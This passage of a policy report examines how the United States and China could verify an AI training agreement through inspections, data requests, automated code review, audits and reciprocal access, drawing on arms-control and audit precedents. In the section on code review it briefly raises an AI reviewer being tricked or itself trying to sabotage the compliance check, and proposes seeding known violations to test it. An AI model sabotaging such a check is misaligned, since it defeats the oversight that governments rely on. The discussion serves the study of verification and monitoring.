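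Whistleblowers raise a similar problem. Under the draft, states would offer them and their families asylum. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret training run could then move to the United States with everything else they knew about Chinese AI. Chinese counterintelligence officers would probably see this as a defection programme. Asylum in a third country would still protect the engineer and might alarm Beijing less.

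### Who should do the inspecting?

An inspector's nationality affects how much the host fears spying and how far the rival believes the result.

| Inspectors | Risk of spying | Rival's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's own nationals | High, but the host knows whom they serve | High |
| Mixed teams that watch one another | Lower, if members answer to different governments | Fairly high, if one member is the rival's |
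| Neutral nationals | Lower, though either power could recruit them | Moderate, and lower if the rival doubts their neutrality or skill |
| International staff | Depends on vetting, equipment and who sees the reports | Moderate |

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors at Votkinsk worked in pairs, but both members served the same government. Pairs of that kind protect inspectors from recruitment by the host. They do little to protect the host, because two Americans could spy together on Washington's orders. A pair made up of an American and a Brazilian would have more reason to report each other. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has a 10% chance of being willing to spy for Washington, and that one's willingness does not depend on the other's:

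0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

Stealing documents together would then be unlikely, but the American could still memorise a diagram without the Brazilian noticing.

Neutral inspectors may be hard to find because few countries have many people who understand the most advanced AI, and both powers would argue over which of those countries were neutral. An international staff would have the recruitment problems described earlier. UNSCOM's history suggests that the staff's equipment and reports would need as much protection as its membership.

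The best choice of inspector probably depends on the task. The rival's nationals could count chips and trace cables, because they would learn little about research from this work and their government would most value having its own witnesses there. Neutral or international staff would be better suited to reading code, although the rival would trust their findings less.

### The draft agreement in detail

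In Scher and colleagues' draft, an Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, would oversee the agreement and appoint a director-general for a four-year term. The director-general would run a Coalition Technical Body to track chips, coordinate inspections and monitor research. Each council member could veto the technical body's decisions.

The article that creates this body sets no nationality rules for its ordinary staff, though every member state would send a representative to its research division. American and Chinese officials would do much of the most sensitive work, including conducting interviews and serving as resident auditors. No one could start a training run above 10^22 operations unless inspectors from both countries were present and had approved it in writing.

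Before such a run, the developer would have to report all its training code and data. The draft protects them in several ways:

- the technical body's staff look at the material under supervision, and a log records what they open
- they do so at the site or through an approved secure system
- safeguards prevent copying and unauthorised disclosure
- inspectors may not take storage devices or data away.

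The developer could use only methods on an approved list. A rival would learn less from a run built from listed methods. But a company with a valuable unpublished method would have to disclose it to get it onto the list, or stop using it in large runs.

The draft's biggest risk of leaks comes after the inspection. The technical body can ask for copies of a model during and after training. Under Article X, it must also give Washington and Beijing everything it receives or generates that is relevant to compliance, and it "does not filter or withhold information" from them. Read literally, this would let the technical body send Washington a Chinese model that an American inspector could not carry out of the building.

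The loss would be limited at first, since the cap is about a third of the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3. But the technical body could approve exceptions for larger training runs, which would produce more valuable models.

The unfiltered clause also conflicts with other parts of the draft. Inspectors investigating a suspected violation are supposed to pass on only what is relevant, reports on research should keep as many secrets as possible, and whistleblowers' identities are to be protected. Yet an engineer's report about a secret Chinese data centre is plainly relevant to compliance, so the clause seems to require the technical body to send it to Beijing. American intelligence about the site would also go to Beijing, which would give Washington a reason not to share it.

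The argument for the clause is still strong. Scher and colleagues expect both powers to insist on doing their own analysis, and neither would want to rely on a summary from an organisation half controlled by its rival. If the technical body reported that a suspicious power reading was harmless, American analysts would want to see the reading.

A narrower clause could provide most of this assurance. The technical body could send both governments every finding, chip count and alarm, but keep weights, code and training data at the host's site, where officials from both countries could examine them without making copies. Whistleblowers' names could stay with a few neutral officials. The drawback is that neither government could re-examine the evidence at home with better software, something the inspecting side would want to do and the host would fear.

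Other parts of the draft give up too much assurance. The council must agree unanimously to a short-notice inspection, so the United States and China could each block one on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, the host has no vote on whether an inspection goes ahead. The draft also requires the host to approve the inspectors.

Sensitive sites, including military ones, could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other states might consider this unfair. A rival would also suspect cheating most at military sites. The draft provides a useful fallback by requiring that chips the technical body cannot verify be switched off. A host could then protect a secret job by stopping it and proving that the chips had no power, which reveals much less than showing inspectors the code.

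### How harmless answers add up

A data request can cover every site at once, and it involves no visitor for the host to escort. Each question may look harmless to the official who answers it, particularly if different officials answer different questions.

Suppose Chinese inspectors ask an American company four questions over a year. In January they ask how much storage a finished model takes up, so they can check the archive, and the answer is 200 gigabytes. In March they ask which number format the chips use, because the agreement restricts it, and the company says each parameter takes two bytes. In June the company reports that the training run used 9 × 10^23 operations, which is below the cap. In September it provides the model's scores on the agreed safety and ability tests.

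The first two answers give the size of the model:

200 billion bytes ÷ 2 = 100 billion parameters

For a simple language model, a common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for every token of text. The amount of training text is therefore:

9 × 10^23 ÷ (6 × 100 billion) = 1.5 trillion tokens

If the test scores match those of Chinese models of the same size that needed 15 trillion tokens, the Chinese developers learn that the American company gets the same result from a tenth as many. Together, the four answers reveal that the company has a very valuable training method, even though none of them mentions one.

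An agreed list of questions would make such combinations easier to spot. Negotiators could state the purpose of each question and word the question so that the answer reveals only what that purpose requires. Inspectors who need to know whether a run stayed under the cap can ask for a yes or no instead of the number of operations. A single host office should keep every past answer and check each new request against those answers and what the rival can find in public sources.

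Yes-or-no questions need limits too. If inspectors may ask whether a site has more than any number of chips they choose, each answer halves the range. For a site with up to 100,000 chips, ten questions are enough to find the number to within about 100:

100,000 ÷ 2^10 ≈ 98

The agreement should therefore fix the thresholds in advance. If a host blurs a figure by adding a random error, it should give the same blurred figure every time. Otherwise the rival can ask 100 times and average the answers, which cuts the typical error to a tenth.

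Rules on how long the inspecting side may keep data are hard to enforce, because nobody can prove that a foreign government has deleted every copy. The host could instead keep the records and give inspectors a cryptographic commitment that would let them detect later changes. Scher considers a version of this in which organisations keep a signed ledger of their code and show selected parts on request. Hosts would probably prefer this to resident auditors, but Scher rates the evidence it provides as weaker. The host would also have to keep the records long enough to settle disputes, and they could be stolen during that time.

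### Code review that returns only findings

Scher thinks automated code review by an AI system is among the best ways to monitor declared organisations. The system could also read experiment logs and research documents, and human reviewers would see a case only when the system found a possible violation.

The number of false alarms would determine how private this was. Suppose that a laboratory makes 10,000 changes to its code each month and the system wrongly flags 1% of them:

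10,000 × 0.01 = 100 changes a month

Foreign reviewers who read all 100 would learn a lot about the laboratory's work. The host's staff could first explain each alarm to a neutral reviewer, and the rival's inspectors would see code only if that failed. The report to the inspectors could also leave out which part of the code caused the alarm.

The inspecting side must also know that the laboratory submitted all its code, including code on machines that the system cannot see. Scher adds that someone might trick the AI reviewer, or that the reviewer might try to sabotage the check. Inspectors could test the reviewer by secretly adding known violations to the material it reads. But the host would have to let them insert files into its systems, which creates another risk, so the test should run on a separate copy.

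### Lessons from company audits

AI companies already give some outsiders access, though it is usually limited. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside evaluators could use a model only as an ordinary customer would. A few government institutes had also seen a model's written reasoning or internal documents. Evaluators mostly worked under confidential contracts with the companies, and their tests covered a single point in time even though companies often updated their systems.

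OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed the safety of each other's systems, so competitors can sometimes agree on access. But both companies are American and took part voluntarily. Treaty inspectors would have to consider that the host might be deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits and consider the top two infeasible today. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

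The proposals for protecting secrets draw on other industries. Auditors could work at the company's offices or on monitored devices, and the company could divide the work so that each auditor saw only part of it. In company mergers, "clean teams" read confidential files but take no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. A treaty could apply the same idea by barring inspectors from jobs at AI companies for several years.

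Some of these protections would be weaker between states. A company can sue an auditor who breaks a confidentiality agreement, but it would struggle to enforce one against a foreign government. Dividing the work among auditors also helps only if they do not share what they learn, and inspectors who worked for one government could combine their findings when they got home.

Technical protection is at an early stage. The privacy-software organisation OpenMined has worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute to try a system that lets an evaluator test a model while both sides keep their secrets. It ran on sealed sections of Nvidia chips, but Brundage and colleagues report that the tests so far involved only small AI systems not in commercial use. These trials are a sensible start for friendly governments, but they provide little evidence of how the system would withstand a hostile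 government.

### An illustration: one visit to a data centre

Everything in this example is invented. American inspectors are visiting a Chinese data centre with 20,480 chips, which China has declared is used to answer customers' queries. The agreement bans training runs above 10^26 operations. The host has wired the chips into 160 groups of 128, with only slow links between the groups.

If each chip performs 10^15 operations per second, one group would need about 25 years to reach the cap. A cheat would have to connect many groups with fast cables. With 48 groups, the run would take about six months:

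10^26 ÷ (48 × 128 × 10^15) = 1.6 × 10^7 seconds, or 188 days

If the inspectors choose ten groups at random, the chance that they find at least one of those 48 is:

1 − (112 × 111 × … × 103) ÷ (160 × 159 × … × 151) ≈ 98%

They therefore need to examine only a sixteenth of the groups, and the host can keep the other 150 covered.

| Stage | What the inspectors do | What the host does |
|---|---|---|
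| Two months before | Propose 12 people, half American and half from third countries | Checks their backgrounds and may reject up to four |
| 24 hours before | Name the site | Clears desks, covers unrelated equipment and leaves all cables in place |
| Arrival | Send in two pairs, each with one American and one third-country inspector | Searches them and keeps their phones, notebooks and instruments |
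| In the hall | Count the racks, draw ten groups by lot and trace their cables | Provides two escorts for each inspector and answers only listed questions |
| Records | Watch randomly chosen hours of film from cameras pointed at the network cables | Keeps the film on site for two years in a cabinet with two locks |
| Departure | Take away one signed page | Searches the inspectors again and destroys their notes in front of them |

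The page gives yes-or-no answers to three questions: whether the number of racks matches the register, whether the ten groups have the declared wiring, and whether the cameras and their seals are intact. The cameras matter because the host might be able to remove forbidden cables within 24 hours.

The inspectors would still remember the doors, the guards and part of the layout, so the host would change its patrols and access codes after they leave. The inspectors would not learn which model the site was running, and they could not rule out a smaller training run inside a single group.

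Suppose one group has an extra cable. The host first shows where it leads. If that does not settle the matter, a third-country inspector examines the equipment at the other end while the American waits outside. If the two sides still disagree, the host switches off the connected groups, and both sides seal the groups' power supply until the governments decide. No one has to hand over code at any stage.

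## What would Washington and Beijing each accept?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither has publicly offered to let the other's inspectors into a data centre, and each has laws that would make it difficult.

### What the two governments have agreed

Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two countries held official talks on AI in May 2024 and then stopped for more than two years. Xiao is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume the talks. China's commerce ministry said officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

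At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for the technology, while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used "AI". Neither side has said what counts as an incident, who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman told the reporter to ask the responsible department, Wallstreetcn reported in *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

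The governments disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in October that the two countries should discuss rules that could apply worldwide, as Xinhua reported in *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts* (2026). The United States would therefore object to an international inspectorate like the IAEA even if spying were not a concern. Inspections between the two countries alone would avoid that objection but fit less well with China's preference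 for the UN.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. He added that the United States and China should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more communication on AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control.

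Bessent described a more specific result, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese account does not mention this pledge. At the end of the month, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how it would work. The pledge extends a November 2024 agreement on AI and the control of nuclear weapons, which *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) had suggested building on. Checking compliance would be extremely intrusive because the evidence would be inside each country's military command systems.

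None of these statements mentions verification or inspection. The two sides may have discussed them in private, but the closest public commitment to either is the exchange of testing practices, which doesn't require access to the other side's buildings. There seems to be no public report that the separate session planned for November took place. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

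People outside government have asked for more. Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked Washington in July to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, urged the two presidents to use their September meeting to gain time for research on keeping AI under control.

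### What the United States fears losing

Bessent calls the American technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails that might endanger that lead. Officials who think this way would see any inspection that helped China catch up as a loss of security, even if the inspectors broke no rules.

American export law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, called a deemed export, even if nothing leaves the country. Under the Export Administration Regulations, a visitor's inspection of equipment counts if it reveals controlled technology or source code. A company might therefore need the same kind of licence to let a Chinese inspector in Virginia read controlled code on a screen as it would to send the code to China. Counting closed racks would probably reveal nothing that the regulations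 control.

Export controls need not prevent inspections, because the government that signed an inspection agreement could also license the disclosures it required. When the Commerce Department tightened its rules on AI chips in 2022, for example, it exempted deemed exports from some of the new licence requirements. But companies would want a written licence before the first visit, since without one, an escort who let inspectors into the wrong room could expose the company to penalties.

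Congress would be harder to satisfy. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 take part. A president could avoid that vote with an executive agreement, but Congress would still control the funding. Since 2011 it has barred NASA and the White House science office from spending on bilateral work with China unless a law authorises it or the agency certifies that it poses no risk of leaking sensitive technology. The science office still spent about $3,500 on talks with Chinese officials that year. Congress's auditors found that this broke the law, although the Justice Department considered the restriction unconstitutional where it interfered with the president's diplomacy. Legislators would probably object more strongly to letting Chinese officials into an American AI laboratory than they did to those talks.

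Spying allegations raised tensions in November. The New York Times had reported that American security services suspected a businesswoman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China called the accusation groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe any secrets were compromised. Bessent said the matter did not come up when Trump met Xi.

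### What China fears exposing

Chinese law gives officials many reasons to refuse a foreign inspector and gives employees many reasons to keep quiet. In 2023 China broadened its counter-espionage law to cover documents, data and objects that concern national security and interests, as well as formal state secrets. A revised state-secrets law, in force since May 2024, requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not classified but could cause harm if released. The 2021 data security law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval.

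Foreign companies find it hard to predict how the Chinese authorities will enforce these rules. In March 2023 the authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five Chinese employees. A technician who told an American inspector how often a site's chips failed could reasonably fear similar treatment. Beijing would therefore have to authorise the answers in advance and promise in writing not to punish staff who gave them. A closed list of questions would make this much easier.

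China may also want to hide the condition of its chip industry. Bessent thinks China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it is trying to build its own, and that it is "probably many years behind". American inspectors could learn whether he is right by seeing how often Chinese chips fail, and Washington might respond by tightening export controls or targeting the most successful manufacturers. China, like Iran, would then have reason to fear inspections even if the inspectors reported honestly.

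Chinese officials also distrust American hardware. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed to meet American export limits on China. It asked the company to explain and document the risk of back doors, hidden means of entry that a manufacturer or government could use. The regulator cited calls in Congress for exported chips to carry tracking functions, and claims by American experts that tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors.

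The regulator published no evidence of a back door, but its suspicion had some basis. A bill in Congress would have required a way to verify the location of exported chips. Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American officials had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The trackers were in the packaging or the servers, so they were not evidence of a back door in the chips, but they would not reassure a Chinese engineer asked by Washington to install an American network tap.

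The suspicion has since spread to software and electrical equipment. Xiao writes that a Chinese government database listed an alleged back-door vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. The United States has restricted imports of Chinese humanoid robots and of power inverters that connect to a network. Even a simple inspection device, such as a power meter, could prompt the same objection as an inverter if it connected to a network. A meter with no network connection, whose readings both sides wrote down, would have a better chance of being accepted.

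### The nuclear laboratories

American and Chinese weapons scientists visited each other in the 1990s. From the middle of the decade, America's Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories ran a joint programme with Chinese institutes, including the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons. The scientists worked on guarding and accounting for nuclear material, export controls and ways to verify a test ban. Washington reviewed the topics, and the programme excluded classified information. In 1998 the two sides demonstrated a system for protecting nuclear material at an institute in Beijing.

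The programme ended in 1999 amid a spying scandal. That May, a select committee of the House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, published a report accusing China of stealing design information on seven American nuclear warheads. The report listed scientific visits among China's methods of collecting secrets. Relations were already very bad, because American bombs had hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade less than three weeks earlier and China had broken off arms control talks. Congress passed a defence law that year that still forbids contact with the Chinese armed forces if it would inappropriately expose American capabilities in any of 12 areas, including access to Defense Department laboratories.

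It is much less clear that the joint programme leaked anything important. An American intelligence assessment that April agreed that China had obtained classified warhead information by spying, but said it had also learned from publications, conferences, contact with foreign scientists and its own research. Nobody could determine how much each source had contributed, according to the assessment. Scholars at Stanford University later criticised the Cox Report for weak evidence and factual errors. Wen Ho Lee, the Los Alamos scientist at the centre of the scandal, spent about nine months in jail before pleading guilty in 2000 to one count of mishandling defence information. The government dropped the other 58 counts.

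The laboratories had nevertheless made themselves easy to criticize. In 1997 Congress's auditors found that Los Alamos and Sandia had obtained background checks on only about 5% of visitors from countries the government considered sensitive. The finding concerned foreign visitors generally, but it left the laboratories unable to show that they had been careful.

The United States also learned a lot from the contacts. Danny Stillman, a former head of intelligence at Los Alamos, toured several Chinese weapons sites in the 1990s, including the nuclear test site at Lop Nur. China presumably wanted to show Americans that its programme was competent. Public debate in the United States focused on what China had gained, partly because a government can't easily publicise what its own visitors learn. The same would probably happen with AI inspections, and a president who wanted to defend them would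 need some results to show the public.

### Visits to buyers of American technology

American officials have continued to visit Chinese companies that bought controlled equipment with possible military uses. They check that the equipment is at the declared address and that the declared customer is using it as promised. Under a 2004 understanding, the Commerce Department asks China's commerce ministry to arrange each visit, and Chinese officials accompany the American ones. China can therefore control the timing and see everything the visitors do.

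By 2022 the visits had almost stopped. Washington blamed Beijing for failing to schedule them, and China's pandemic restrictions also made travel difficult. In October 2022 the Commerce Department said that if a government prevented a check for 60 days, the department would put the company on a list of unverified buyers. After another 60 days, it could add the company to a stricter blacklist that cuts off most American technology. About two dozen Chinese companies came off the first list that December after successful checks, and 27 more came off in August 2023.

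WuXi Biologics, a Chinese drug manufacturer, shows why a company might welcome an inspector. Its shares fell by more than a fifth in February 2022 when the US Commerce Department added two of its subsidiaries to the unverified list. American officials later visited, and the department removed both. The company had a strong financial reason to cooperate, and the inspectors needed to check only particular equipment, so they had little reason to see its other work.

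These visits are a useful precedent for counting imported AI chips. They are less useful for anything else, because only China is inspected and it tolerates the visits in return for goods. As Chinese data centres switch to domestic chips, Washington will have less to withhold.

### The auditors in Hong Kong

The closest recent precedent for a request to see sensitive records comes from the stock market. American law requires a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. China refused for more than a decade to let the board see complete audit papers, partly because the papers might contain state secrets. In 2020 Congress threatened to ban trading in any company whose auditor the board had been unable to inspect for three years in a row. About 200 Chinese companies faced removal from American exchanges.

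The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022. The American board said that it alone would choose which firms and audits to examine, that it would see complete, unredacted papers, and that it could interview anyone involved. Inspectors could read some especially sensitive information, such as personal data, but not copy it. China's securities regulator described the agreement differently, saying that the papers would pass through Chinese authorities and that Chinese officials would take part in the interviews.

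More than 30 American inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong. They examined eight audits by KPMG Huazhen and PwC's Hong Kong office and found serious deficiencies in seven. In December 2022 the board announced that it had obtained complete access, which removed the immediate threat to the companies' listings.

Both sides had made concessions. Beijing had earlier proposed dropping a rule that Chinese regulators must lead inspections of this kind, so its secrecy laws proved more flexible than they had seemed. Washington agreed that Chinese officials would take part and that the inspections would be held outside the mainland. Two weeks before the agreement, the most sensitive companies, five large state-owned firms including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Leaving meant China could protect their papers without refusing the inspectors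 anything.

An AI agreement could use several of these arrangements, including a neutral location, reading without copying and host officials in the interview room. It could not let the most sensitive sites withdraw, because those are where a rival would expect a forbidden training run. It would also need a comparable penalty for refusal. The threat of losing access to American chips might once have been enough, but Bessent says that China is ordering few of the chips it may legally buy. Beijing can also apply pressure, because the United States depends on Chinese rare earths. ABC News reported that the United States was still asking in September for shipments to return to what it called appropriate levels. Each country could therefore punish a refusal, but a trade war would be a clumsy way to settle a dispute over access to a site.

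### What researchers in both countries propose

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Shih and colleagues published their joint study, hosted by the Safe AI Forum, which promotes international dialogue on AI safety. The 12 authors include Chinese scholars such as Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong and Western ones such as Jeffrey Ding and Sören Mindermann. They draw on past cooperation to ask what the two countries could realistically check, and argue that verification could help the countries cooperate on more cross-border risks.

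The first step is to turn broad aims into concrete claims that someone can check. For example, Xi has called for keeping AI under human control, but no inspector could confirm that as it stands. The claim "This site has not trained a model above the agreed limit" is much easier to test, though it covers only a small part of what Xi presumably meant.

Shih and colleagues describe three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Most of the methods proposed for AI fit into this scheme. Visits, interviews and audits are forms of oversight, cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs are proof-based, and monitored chips or data centres are infrastructure-based. The counterintelligence risk to the host comes from people under oversight and from equipment under infrastructure-based verification. Proof-based methods need the least access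 but are also the furthest from covering a whole data centre.

The study does not announce an agreed scheme and leaves the practical arrangements to further research and discussion with officials and companies. It also discusses how the two countries could develop the methods in a way both would trust. That may be the most valuable part for the hosts' security services, which would be more likely to accept a device their own engineers had helped to design. The nuclear laboratories followed this principle until 1999.

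### Safety research that rivals could share

The two countries could begin with joint research that does not help either side build more powerful models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers whether joint projects might advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm, and concludes that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable. Designing a better seal for a server cabinet, for instance, would reveal almost nothing about how to train a model.

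Testing for dangerous capabilities is a harder case. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers it among the most valuable things the two countries could share, including tests of whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. It recommends limited exchanges, and suggests that experts outside government meet to discuss the less sensitive topics. Research on the safety of the most advanced models is newer in China than in the United States, so the United States would probably give more than it received at first.

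How much these exchanges leaked would depend on how detailed they were. Neither government would reveal anything new by saying that it tests whether models can help someone make biological weapons. Describing how testers draw out a model's hidden abilities would be riskier, because a developer could use the same technique to improve a product. The test questions might help a terrorist as well as a rival, and results for an unreleased model would show how far its developer had progressed. Bessent's proposed exchange of good practices could involve any of these, and neither government has said which it would include.

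Xiao suggests a joint technical group that meets regularly to discuss testing, incident reporting and responsible release. It could meet online or in a third country, because scientists from both countries now worry that attending such meetings will cause them trouble with visas or employers. Those fears reduce leaks, but they prevent the contacts through which future inspectors and escorts might learn how the other side works.

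IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes another possible start, adapting the format of the two countries' talks on military safety at sea. Technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists would join working groups and review incidents together afterwards. However, China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that competition over chips, talent and military uses leaves the AI talks vulnerable too.

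Xiao had asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. The meeting went ahead. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes it as warm, with the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. An incident channel can probably survive restrictions timed like this. Inspections would be more fragile, because they need the host's cooperation every week.

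### Is equal access fair?

Both governments say they want reciprocity. The White House titled its fact sheet on Xi's September visit *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Chinese officials speak of "respect, fairness and reciprocity". Neither government has said what reciprocity would mean for inspections, where the two sides have different secrets and different numbers of sites.

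An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose the United States has 50 large AI sites and China has ten, and each may make five randomly chosen visits a year. The chance that inspectors visit a particular site is:

American site: 5 ÷ 50 = 10%

Chinese site: 5 ÷ 10 = 50%

If each country hid a forbidden training run at one site and both sides made the same number of visits, American inspectors would be five times as likely to visit the right one. China could fairly say that this gave it much weaker assurance. To give both sides a 50% chance of visiting the right site, Chinese inspectors would need 25 visits a year and American inspectors five. The United States would then have foreign officials walking past its guards and cameras five times as often as China would.

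| Meaning of reciprocity | What it would look like | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| The same rules and number of visits | Five visits each | China gets less assurance from each visit |
| The same chance of finding a violation | 25 visits to American sites, five to Chinese ones | The United States hosts most of the inspectors |
| Unequal access in exchange for something else | More access to one country's sites in return for trade or military concessions | Each side may think it has paid too much |

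The missile treaties came closest to identical rules for both sides. The INF Treaty applied the same basic rules to the United States and the Soviet Union, although they opened very different numbers of sites. Scher and colleagues also give the United States and China equal roles in their draft agreement. Identical rules are easy to explain to a legislature, and they discourage a government from demanding access that it would not grant at home. They also limit each kind of inspection to what the more worried side will accept. If Washington refused to show code and Beijing refused to show records of chip failures, neither country would have to show its code or its chip-failure records.

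Unequal access has worked when one side wanted something else badly enough. China accepted American auditors to keep its companies on American exchanges, and START's negotiators traded access to missile plants for protection of American bombers. Such bargains can let each side protect what it most wants to hide. For example, American inspectors might examine the training code of a Chinese model whose weights were already public, while Chinese inspectors in the United States checked only chips and cables. But Beijing would want large concessions in return for accepting such visibly unequal terms, which might remind Chinese officials of the unequal treaties that foreign powers imposed on China in the nineteenth century.

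Because the United States leads, equal access looks like a bad deal to Washington. How bad depends on the size of the lead and on what the agreement prevents. If Chinese models are only a few months behind, as recent scores suggest, what an inspector learned could save China a few months at most. If Washington expected its lead to grow, it would have more to protect and less reason to accept a limit on training. The same difficulty appears in Coe and Vaynman's theory, in which an agreement fails once a rival would gain more by exploiting what its inspectors have learned than by complying.

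China's position could also change. It may be afraid to show its chips while they are weak but glad to show them in five years if they have improved, much as it let American scientists tour its nuclear sites. By then the United States might have more to learn from Chinese factories, and could ask for the equal access that its officials would refuse today.
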